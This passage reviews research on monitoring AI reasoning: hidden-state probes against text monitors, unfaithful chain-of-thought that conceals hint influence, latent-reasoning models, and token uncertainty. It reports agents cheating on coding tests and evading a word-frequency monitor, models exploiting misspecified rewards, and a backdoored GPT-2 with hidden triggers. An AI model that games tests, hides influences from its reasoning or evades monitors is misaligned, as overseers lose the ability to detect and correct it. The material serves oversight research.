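Jiang and colleagues then used the monitors' scores as a penalty while training the agent further. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. A strong penalty based on hidden states reduced this to between 1% and 5%, while the weakest one tested left it at 81%. When the penalty was based on word frequencies, the agent found ways to cheat that the monitor missed, mostly by leaving out comments. The monitor's AUROC on passing solutions dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating rose back to 46% of them. A hidden-state monitor not used in this training still flagged 96% of those cheating solutions.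 But a penalty based on the full set of 22 file features also kept cheating to 1.2% over the same number of training steps, so the failure of the word-frequency monitor does not extend to all text monitors.

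## What hidden states show that the written reasoning leaves out

A reasoning model's hidden states can reveal its final answer well before the text does. In *Reasoning Theater*, researchers at Harvard University and the AI company Goodfire measured this delay in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. Both models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a popular general-knowledge test, mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to solve.

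### Three ways to find the answer early

The researchers cut each trace at many points. At every cut, they tried to predict the option the model would finally choose, whether or not it was correct.

Their main tool was an attention probe on one layer's hidden states, which gives a probability for each answer option. They trained it on randomly shortened traces so that it would work at any point in the reasoning. On R1's MMLU traces, the best probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe that used a single token was right 32% of the time, barely more than an attention probe trained on random labels (28%). Information about the answer therefore seems to be present at only some tokens, which fits the large benefit of pooling in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' work on harmful answers.

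In the next method, forced answering, the researchers end the reasoning at the cut, write the opening of the final answer for the model, and read off the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D. This needs no training, but it takes an extra run of the model at every cut.

The text monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the question and the reasoning up to the cut. Its instructions were to infer which option the model was leaning towards, without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

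### Recall questions and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only as the text went on. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, most closely for R1. The researchers summarise the pattern as the difference between the slopes of the probe's and monitor's accuracy curves, averaged over the trace. This difference is large when the probe can predict the answer from the start, because its curve is nearly flat while the monitor's climbs, and close to zero when the text reveals the answer as fast as the hidden states do.

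| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The unit appears to be accuracy per full trace, so 0.417 would mean that the monitor narrowed its accuracy gap with the probe by roughly 42 percentage points between the first step and the last. The difference between the two benchmarks is very large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS.

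Part of the contrast could come from the probes, because the researchers trained them on MMLU and applied them to GPQA-Diamond unchanged. The probes reached only 68% on GPQA-Diamond for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, averaged over all positions. But forced answering involves no training and shows the same pattern, so weak probes cannot be the whole explanation.

How hard a question is also depends on the model. On MMLU, average probe accuracy was 55% for a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for one with 32 billion and 88% for the full model. The smaller models apparently have to work out answers that the full model can recall, so their written reasoning matches their hidden states more closely.

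The monitor's instructions matter more for whether hidden states beat text. A monitor that has to abstain until the text shows a preference measures what the text has revealed so far, not what a good reader could predict. R1 answers most MMLU questions correctly, and so would many other language models. A reader free to solve the questions could therefore predict most of R1's choices before any reasoning. The MMLU result shows that R1's answer appears late in its text, but it doesn't rule out that a text monitor could have predicted the answer earlier.

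### Backtracking and early exit

If a model has settled on an answer early, any doubts it writes later might be part of the performance too. To check, the researchers had Gemini mark the steps where a trace backtracks, reconsiders or reports a sudden realisation. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 2.0 marked steps per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

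The confident traces still contained about half as many such steps as those with large belief shifts, so *Reasoning Theater* overstates the result when its abstract says the steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts. Hard questions may also both lower the model's confidence and make it reconsider more often, in which case a particular "wait" need not mark a change in its prediction.

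The researchers found no consistent close link in time between belief shifts and reconsideration in the text. They defined a belief shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer between two steps. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the text sometimes seemed to change before the probe did. The results also depended heavily on the window length and the size of the shift.

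Individual traces show both patterns. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, though the probe assigned one option a probability above 90% from the first step. Another question asked what a line of Python 2-style code would output in Python 3. The probe's probability for the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 began discussing the differences between the versions, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction both changed.

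The probe's confidence was close to its actual accuracy, so an operator can save computation by stopping the model once that confidence passes a threshold and using the probe's answer. The abstract gives token savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In the detailed results for R1, the savings are 68% on MMLU at a 95% threshold and 50% on GPQA-Diamond at an 80% threshold. Both keep 97% of the original performance, so the abstract's figures presumably reflect other thresholds. On GPQA-Diamond, the GPT-OSS probe was overconfident, so it would stop some traces too soon.

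### A settled answer is not a hidden motive

When R1 settles on one of four options and then discusses them all, its text is long and reveals the choice late, but anyone who reads to the end learns the answer. The researchers attribute this to training, in which reward depends mainly on the final answer, so there is little pressure on the model to be brief or to state a conclusion as soon as it has one. A hidden motive is a different problem because the text may state the answer promptly and give respectable reasons for it without ever mentioning what caused it.

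Decoding an answer early is therefore weak evidence that hidden states are good for risk scoring. The probe learned to predict a letter, and choosing option B on a history question is harmless no matter when the model settles on it. Early decoding is much more useful when the outcome itself is dangerous, such as complying with a harmful request, than when the danger lies in the reason for an answer. If one model picks B because it knows the subject and another copies B from a leaked answer key, a probe that predicts answers should give the same output for both. A monitor for hidden influence has to distinguish these cases, so a fair test has to hold the answer constant.

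### Detecting a hint that the trace never mentions

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, ran such a test on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks without a hint, and then again with a hint towards each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a tag in the prompt that marked the "correct" choice. Mirtaheri and Belkin call the model's reasoning motivated if the hint made it switch to the hinted option, and aligned if it had already chosen that option without the hint, so the final answer is the same in both cases. A keyword filter removed the reasoning traces that mentioned the hint.

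Their probe uses a single hidden state, taken either just before the reasoning starts or at its end. It scores a new vector $x$ by its similarity to each training vector $x'$:

$$K_M(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top} M (x-x')}\right).$$

$L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ sets how much each direction counts. After each fit, the method measures which directions change the prediction most, gives them more weight in $M$, and fits the probe again. It does this for ten rounds. This makes the probe more flexible than a linear probe, and it performed better on this task.

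The text monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the prompt with the hint, the full trace, the answer and a description of how the hint was inserted. At the end of the reasoning, the probe had a higher AUROC than this monitor on all three models, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. Before the reasoning began, the probe did about as well as the monitor did with the full trace. That comparison leaves out cases where the model resists the hint and keeps its own answer, which an early monitor in real use couldn't exclude in advance. With those cases included, the early probe's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

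The probe may not be detecting rationalisation. A hint towards the right answer usually matches the answer a competent model would have given anyway, while a hint towards a wrong one usually doesn't, so the probe could do well just by detecting that the hint conflicts with the model's own answer. That would still be a useful warning, but a monitor that reads only the text could get much of it by solving the question and comparing the result with the hint.

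The probe was also trained on labels from thousands of questions, whereas GPT-5-nano had only instructions. In Oldfield and colleagues' similar experiment with hints, training on labels mattered far more than access to the original activations. A text monitor trained on the same labels might therefore close much of the gap with the probe, but Mirtaheri and Belkin don't report that comparison.

They also tested whether a probe can recover the hint itself. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's opinion as the hint, a probe on one middle layer identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end, but midway through its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. When the model follows the hint, though, the hinted letter is also the letter it is about to write, so the probe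 could be picking up the answer. Recovery at the end was also high when the model didn't follow the hint, which suggests that the probe isn't only picking up the answer. The model can still access the hint midway through the reasoning, because the hint is in the prompt and any later token can draw on it through attention.

### How often the text is silent

How much a hidden-state monitor could add depends on how often the written reasoning leaves out what influenced the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, models did not acknowledge the hint in 11.8% of 10,506 cases across 12 models. The share varied greatly with the type of hint. It was 2.4% when a professor's opinion swayed the model, about 17% for an earlier answer or for leaked information, and 38% for a visual pattern, though that last figure is based on only 186 cases.

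The 11.8% is a rough figure. The study searched for keywords such as "professor", "source" or "pattern", so it could miss a paraphrase or count a word used for another reason. It also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint as influenced, but did not check whether the model would have made the same mistake without the hint. Some of the silent cases may therefore involve no influence.

The models also differed in how much of their reasoning appeared in their answers to the user. The hint appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and in none of its 819 answers, so reading the trace should help a monitor of this model a great deal.

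### What a reader gains from the full trace

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested this on GPT-OSS-120B and two other models. They added one false sentence to each medical question, either a fabricated clinical claim or a bare statement that a wrong option was correct. The monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, read a trace or a final response alongside a clean copy of the case and scored how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the decision. They gave it neither the false sentence nor the correct answer.

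The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.89 when it read GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning trace, against about 0.75 for every other output, including the same model's final response. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 46% of the corrupted decisions from that trace and no more than 18% from any other output. The trace of the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B initially gave no better recall than its response, so access to a trace is not enough by itself. When the researchers told the monitor what corrupted reasoning tends to look like, recall rose to 78% for GPT-OSS-120B's trace and 41% for the smaller model's. They derived this guidance from the same data they tested it on, so it may help less on new cases.

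Influence was harder to detect when the models did not mention it in their text, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.22 lower than when they did. The bare statement changed the models' answers more often than the fabricated claim did, but the models mentioned it less often.

But a trace that never mentions the false sentence can still carry its effect. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from the 14-billion-parameter model, all ending in the false answer, and cut each one at several points. They attached the part before each cut to the clean question, which omits the false sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any tendency towards the false answer therefore had to come from the words of the trace. In the median trace, the false answer reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through for fabricated claims and 72% of the way through for bare statements. Some of that later rise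 may be the model settling on an answer as it normally would, since the experiment had no comparison with uncorrupted traces. Hidden states might reveal the influence sooner, but the study did not train any probes.

The trace helped the monitor much less in an experiment on user preferences. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave models a clue to what a user believes, such as their political leaning. The clue appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output. The monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, then judged whether the model had tailored its answer to the user's preference. With the context, the answer and the trace, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. The trace accounted for 0.010 to 0.019 of this when the clue was in the user's message, and for no detectable amount when it came from a tool.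 GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained 0.020 to 0.027 from the trace.

The two studies gave their monitors different starting information, which probably explains much of the disagreement, since a trace is most useful when the monitor lacks part of the context. Gema and colleagues showed the monitor the context with the clue in it, so it could compare the preference with the answer. In the medical study, the question contained no sign of the outside influence, so only the model's own words could reveal it.

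GPT-5.6-Luna also did worse where models more often followed the preference without writing in their traces that they had decided to (a correlation of −0.54 across 32 combinations of model and type of clue). The labels may also have lowered its scores, because some answers probably matched the preference by chance. Each topic had only two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers matched.

Telling the monitor exactly what to look for doesn't solve the problem either. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, the monitor knew which detail might have influenced the model. In two of four settings, it still detected 41 to 46 percentage points fewer of the shifts in the model's choices when the prompt mentioned the detail only in passing than when the prompt ordered the model to act on the detail and conceal it. Detection improved, from 12% to 51% in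 one setting, when the model had to connect several scattered facts before the detail could affect its choice. Like the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, this suggests that the written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer.

A stronger monitor can help only if the written reasoning contains evidence of the problem. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that contradicted the stated task. The rewards favoured answers over the word limit, code that passed some tests but not all, and, when the model acted as a judge, responses by Google's Gemini models over equally good ones by Anthropic's Claude. A GPT-5.6-Luna monitor that saw the task and the reasoning trace, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward. On the word-limit task,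 the model often discussed how to stay within the limit in its trace, then wrote an answer that was sometimes three times too long.

GPT-5.6-Luna scored only 0.09 and 0.12 higher on average than the weaker GPT-4.1-mini on two versions of g-mean². On the word-limit task, the gains came from traces that listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long answer. On the coding task, they came from traces that included a draft of the program, which a capable reader could check for errors. There was no gain on the judging task because the traces rarely discussed which company's model had written a response.

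Yan and Hewitt also gave the judging traces to a model without this training and let it write the final scores. It often reproduced the bias because many of the traces ended with the biased scores, and the model copied them. A single lopsided score looks like an ordinary opinion, so the preference for Gemini is visible only across many judgments. A classifier trained on labelled examples might learn to recognise this preference from hidden states, or from the scores and model names in the text, but the study tested only monitors that worked from instructions.

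## Monitoring models that reason without writing it down

Some models carry out their intermediate steps as vectors and write only the answer, so a monitor has no chain of thought to read. It has to work with the question, the answer and whatever it can recover from the vectors.

### How latent reasoning works

An ordinary language model turns its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and takes that token's embedding (the vector that stands for it) as its next input. COCONUT, a method that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skips the token. After a marker that opens the latent phase, the model feeds its last hidden state $h_t$ straight back in as the next input:

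$$e_{t+1} = h_t.$$

After a fixed number of these steps, often six, a closing marker switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes its answer. The vectors it fed back are called its latents.

Training starts from worked solutions in text. The first latent stage replaces the first written step with one or more latents, the next stage replaces the first two, and so on until no text is left between question and answer. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a latent need not encode the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective rewards latents for helping to predict later reasoning, and they do not intend the latents to map back to language.

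*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as teacher and student at once. The teacher learns to write out the steps and the answer, while the student produces six latents in place of the steps and then the answer. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states at the colon in "The answer is:" towards the teacher's. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, a GPT-2 model trained this way scored 43.7%, against 44.1% with written steps, and took about a third of the time. The gap was wider for the larger Llama-3.2-1B, at 55.6% against 61.6%.

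Neither method tells the model which latent should hold which step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add a second language model, the decoder, which has to write step $k$ from latent $z_k$ alone. For a step with tokens $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2}, \dots$ the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\sum_t \log p(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,<t}),$$

and it trains the latents as well as the decoder. The model doesn't need the decoder to answer questions, but a monitor can keep it to translate latents into text.

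CODI's latent phase involves no randomness, so its latents can help only a reader who cannot rerun the model.

### Two ways to turn latents into text

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to a latent $z_k$. If $W$ is the matrix that converts hidden states into token scores, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wz_k)$ gives a probability for every token, and a reader looks at the top few. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives the example of someone who solves three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The top tokens for three of COCONUT's latents were 30, 40 and 70, which are the minutes spent on crosswords, on sudokus and in total.

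This often works on arithmetic. When CODI answered correctly, Shen and colleagues found the right intermediate results among the top five tokens 97.1% of the time for one-step problems and 75.0% for three-step problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for the whole solution, including the numbers that went into each step, and found it in at most 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model.

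Both searches started from a known solution, which a monitor doesn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also generated candidate steps and tested each one by changing the prompt to see whether the decoded tokens changed as expected. They could verify a trace for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones, and an operator would probably most want to understand the incorrect ones.

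Decoded tokens may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control model with COCONUT's curriculum but put learned placeholder tokens where the latents would be, so the model didn't feed its hidden states back to itself. Its decoded tokens matched the known intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Removing CODI's latents altogether lowered its accuracy on arithmetic from 41.8% to 25.6%, but its accuracy on logic puzzles stayed at 80.0%. A monitor could still use such tokens to score risk, because that requires only a reliable correlation, but a human reviewer shouldn't read them as the model's reasons.

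A trained decoder can write complete, fluent steps that don't reflect what the latent contains. In the loss above, each token depends on the latent and on the tokens before it. Once the decoder has written "16−7=", it can fill in the 9 without the latent, so a correct equation is weak evidence of what the latent contains. If the latent contains almost nothing, the decoder can still reduce its loss by writing the kind of step that was common in training. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that decoders of this type always see the correct earlier tokens in training but continue from their own output in use, so one early mistake can lead to a well-formed step that has nothing to do with the problem.

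*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov) includes examples of SIM-CoT's decoded latents. Asked where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the model correctly chose Fort Knox, but the decoder output "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" three times, then a close variant three more times. Its output for a question about snakes was much the same. These failures are easy to spot, but a plausible sentence about gold that didn't reflect the model's reasoning would have been harder to catch. When the logit lens fails, it mostly returns stray words such as "typically" and "generally", which are unlikely to be mistaken for reasoning.

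### The Out-of-Sight experiment

Ferreira and colleagues built four kinds of model from Llama-3.2-1B: one that answers immediately, one that writes short steps first, a CODI model and a SIM-CoT model. Each kind answered GSM8k problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions from ECQA, with and without a hint from the user suggesting an answer. They counted a case as positive if the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one.

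The hint in the test is always the correct answer, unlike in many experiments with models that write out their reasoning. If the hint were wrong, the model would rarely have given the same answer without it, so a monitor could usually infer the label just by comparing the answer with the hint.

The published CODI and SIM-CoT models didn't rely on these hints in maths. Their accuracy fell from about 56% to 30% when the prompt contained the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all the models to exploit hints, saving versions as reliance grew. By the end, accuracy was at least 93% with the hint and had barely changed without it.

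If a model nearly always follows a correct hint, the cases labelled positive are the questions it would have got wrong without the hint, so a monitor can score well by judging how hard each question is for that model. That may be how a text monitor reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the model that answers immediately, where the monitor saw only the question, the hint and an answer with no reasoning.

The monitors were:

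- a baseline that raises an alarm whenever the answer matches the hint;
- a prompted reader, Qwen3-14B, which had instructions but no training and was used only on written steps;
- a trained reader, a language model fine-tuned on labelled cases, which saw the hinted question and the visible output, in some versions with the top ten logit-lens tokens for each latent or the decoder's text added;
- an attention probe on the hidden states of six layers at the answer tokens.

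Each table cell gives two AUROCs, one for the familiar test set and one for an unfamiliar set (SVAMP for maths, SIQA for common sense). The familiar-set AUROC is calculated from the unfamiliar-set AUROC and the average change that Ferreira and colleagues report, so it may be off by 0.01. All figures are averages over the saved versions.

| Maths: GSM8k / SVAMP | Immediate answer | Written steps | CODI | SIM-CoT |
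|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches hint | 0.74 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| Prompted reader | – | 0.88 / 0.87 | – | – |
| Trained reader, visible text | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| Trained reader, with logit lens | – | – | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.79 |
| Trained reader, with decoder text | – | – | – | 0.83 / 0.74 |
| Probe on answer tokens | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.85 |

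| Common sense: ECQA / SIQA | Immediate answer | Written steps | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches hint | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Prompted reader | – | 0.67 / 0.62 | – | – |
| Trained reader, visible text | 0.71 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| Trained reader, with logit lens | – | – | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| Trained reader, with decoder text | – | – | – | 0.80 / 0.63 |
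| Probe on answer tokens | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.53 |

### Does latent reasoning make monitoring harder?

In maths, latent reasoning is harder to monitor from visible text alone than written reasoning. The trained reader scored 0.92 on the model with written steps and 0.81 on both latent models. Adding logit-lens tokens recovered most of this difference on GSM8k but added only 0.01 to 0.02 on SVAMP. The decoder's text helped little on GSM8k and made the reader worse on SVAMP. Transfer to SVAMP may have been weak because the reader saw only ten tokens per latent. In a CODI model with the same base, Dilgren and Wiegreffe needed about 5,000 tokens to cover 90% of the probability on a typical problem.

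The written steps were useful in maths because they often contradicted the answer. For example, one model calculated 80 and then gave the hinted 60. The last calculation disagreed with the answer in 79% of positive cases and 4% of negative ones. A rule that flagged only this mismatch would have an AUROC of about 0.88, the same as Qwen3-14B's. On the common-sense questions, the chosen option was missing from the reasoning in 26% of positive cases and 7% of negative ones, so a similar rule would reach only about 0.60. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in positive cases with reasoning from a random question, the trained reader's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which supports their view that the reader depends on such mismatches.

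A probe with access to hidden states monitored all four kinds of model equally well on GSM8k. It used the answer tokens, and its decisions depended mostly on the answer itself. Because it did just as well on the model that has no latent reasoning, the result doesn't show that it was reading latent reasoning in the others. Ferreira and colleagues also tested monitors limited to the reasoning. In maths, a probe on the latents mostly beat a reader of logit-lens text, but the reader mostly beat the probe on written steps. Scores were generally lower on common-sense questions.

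Small differences between the columns mean little because the models' negative cases weren't equally hard. The baseline catches every positive case by definition, so its AUROC is $1 - f/2$, where $f$ is the share of negative cases in which the answer matches the hint. On GSM8k, $f$ is about 84% for the model with written steps and 52% for the one that answers immediately. In the other 48% of that model's negative cases, its answer doesn't match the hint, so any monitor can easily recognise them as negative.

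Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access matter more than whether the reasoning is latent. Their results on familiar data support this, but on unfamiliar common-sense questions, probe scores fell by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the other two models. SIM-CoT's probe scored close to chance and below the baseline. Supervising every latent with a decoder therefore didn't make SIM-CoT easier to monitor, at least in this setting.

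### Probing for an implanted fault

A hint changes the answer, but in *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) looked for a fault that usually leaves the answer unchanged. Ramjee trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in the style of COCONUT on 10,000 short social dilemmas, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning written by GPT-4o. The training paired an arming trigger in the prompt with immoral reasoning but a moral final action, unless a release trigger was also present, in which case the final action was immoral. In testing, the model acted immorally in 87.6% of cases with both triggers and morally in more than 91% of cases with one or neither.

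Ramjee trained a linear probe on each of six latents to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. He then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither, two cases in which the model's actions look alike. AUROC fell steadily from 0.951 at the first latent to 0.651 at the sixth. Averaging all six gave 0.761, worse than the first latent alone, although pooling helped Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes on written reasoning. Two of Ramjee's tables give different sizes for the decline, with accuracy at the sixth latent of 58.3% in one and 74.0% in the other.

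Ramjee interprets the decline as a sign that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it. However, the arming trigger separates the two classes in both training and testing, so the probe may have learned to detect the trigger, and the decline could be the trigger's trace fading from the latents. The release trigger alone left the latents almost unchanged, which suggests that the probe doesn't react to every extra token. But the model could ignore the release trigger when it appeared alone, whereas it had to detect the arming trigger to reason as trained. A better control would be a trigger that switches the model between two harmless styles of reasoning. Ramjee also didn't test a text monitor, which could find the arming trigger with a simple search of the prompt if it were given the trigger in advance.

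Ramjee recommends monitoring the earliest latents, while Ferreira and colleagues had the most success monitoring at the answer. These are compatible, because a hint that determines the answer should leave evidence at the answer, but a disposition that the answer doesn't express may not. An operator who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect would have to monitor both places.

Both experiments used models with at most about a billion parameters and trained them to show the behaviour that the monitors had to detect. The labels also required knowing the fault in advance. Ferreira and colleagues had to know which sentence was the hint to rerun every question without it, and Ramjee had inserted the triggers himself. A developer can look for unexpected misconduct by reading written traces, then label examples of it to train a probe. If the model reasons in latents, the developer would first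 have to notice the misconduct in its behaviour, or rely on decoded text that may not reflect what the latents contain.

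## Token uncertainty as a warning of failed reasoning

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token as it writes, so a monitor can measure the model's uncertainty with almost no extra computation and without interpreting the text. Most research on these measurements is about predicting wrong answers, which are much easier to label than dangerous behaviour.

### Measuring uncertainty at one token

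At a given position in the text, let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ and $p_{(1)}$ the largest of these probabilities. The entropy $H$ and the negative log-probability of the top token $L$ are

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad L = -\log_2 p_{(1)}.$$

| Probabilities of four tokens | Entropy | Negative log-probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.62 bits | 0.15 bits |
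| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.85 bits | 1.32 bits |

The four entropy terms for the confident distribution are 0.14, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.11 bits. The negative log-probability of the top token doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If the top token has probability 0.5, its negative log-probability is 1 bit whether one other token has the remaining 0.5 or three share it equally. The entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 1.79 bits in the second.

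High uncertainty at a single token is weak evidence of failed reasoning. A model may give similar probabilities to "So", "Then" and "Next" at the start of a sentence, and the choice rarely affects the answer. Monitors therefore combine uncertainty values from many tokens.

How much a monitor can measure also depends on how many token probabilities the developer's interface returns. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) collected the top 200 probabilities per token from open-weight models but only the top 20 from GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro. It left out Claude models, which returned no token probabilities at the time.

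### Uncertainty over the whole trace

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) treat uncertainty as a series of measurements whose shape may reveal an error. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on school maths problems from GSM8K and small logic problems from ProntoQA.

At every token, they recorded three measures:

- the entropy;
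- $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token;
- how strongly that probability would respond to small changes in the model's weights.

The $p(1-p)$ measure peaks at $p = 0.5$ and equals 0.09 at both $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$, so it doesn't distinguish a strong preference from a very weak one. Grünefeld and colleagues also calculated all three measures for the model's eventual answer at each point in the trace, which gave six series per trace.

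They summarised each series with five numbers. Three are its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace. The other two are the slope of a straight line fitted to the series and $r^2$, which measures how closely the values follow that line. If entropy falls in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.2 bits over 400 tokens, the slope is −0.001 bits per token and $r^2$ is 1. If the values scatter around the same line, the slope is unchanged but $r^2$ is lower. They then used logistic regression on all 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was correct. The table compares this classifier's AUROC with that of one using only the five numbers for next-token entropy.

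| Model | GSM8K, all features | GSM8K, entropy only | ProntoQA, all features | ProntoQA, entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.799 | 0.811 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.550 | 0.532 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.519 | 0.544 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.664 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.657 | 0.600 |

The highest score with all features was 0.807, but the same method could barely predict that model's errors on ProntoQA. The full profile also measures more than token uncertainty. On GSM8K, sensitivity to the weights by itself achieved AUROCs of 0.778 and 0.757 for the two Llama models, nearly matching the full profile. Calculating this sensitivity requires the weights and a backward pass for every token, so an operator who receives only output probabilities should expect results closer to those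 in the entropy columns.

The best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens of each trace. An operator could therefore stop a failing attempt early, but many school maths problems take fewer than 300 tokens to solve, so the first 300 may contain most of the reasoning for models that don't write long traces.

Uncertainty was generally higher in incorrect traces and usually fell less as they went on. The abstract also describes a steeper decline in correct traces, but the paper's discussion associates the steeper slope with incorrect ones. Most measures followed a straight line more closely in correct traces for Llama 3.1 but in incorrect traces for the reasoning models, so linearity is not a consistent sign of failed reasoning.

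One example shows how hard it is to locate an error from a peak in uncertainty. Qwen 3 was asked how much more likely one dice outcome was than another, and correctly calculated the probabilities as 50% and 25%. It then gave the ratio, 200%, instead of the expected difference, 25%. Its uncertainty when it chose the ratio was about 2.4 times the average for the surrounding 200 tokens. But the largest peaks in both this trace and a correct one came at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, where there was no error.

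Grünefeld and colleagues compared their classifier with Self-Certainty, a score that averages how far each token's distribution is from uniform. Self-Certainty scored between 0.49 and 0.73 on GSM8K and matched the full profile for Qwen 3. It uses no labelled examples, so the classifier's training may explain some of the profile's lead on the other models. They did not compare the classifier with a language model that reads the trace, although such a model could check the working directly on maths problems.

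### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

Errors may be easiest to detect near where they begin. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to judge each paragraph of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition maths problems. More than 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid fell in the first 30% of the trace, and average entropy spiked at these points. In over 20% of failed traces, restarting from the last valid paragraph could still produce the right answer.

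The 85% figure partly reflects how much the model writes after the error, because failed traces tend to be long. An error in paragraph 10 of a 20-paragraph solution is halfway through, but if the model then writes 50 paragraphs, the same error falls in the first 20%.

Thoria and colleagues used the timing of the warning to define two kinds of failure. In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, and uncertainty over the first part of the trace predicts the failure better than uncertainty over all of it. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and the prediction keeps improving as more of the trace is included, up to the full trace.

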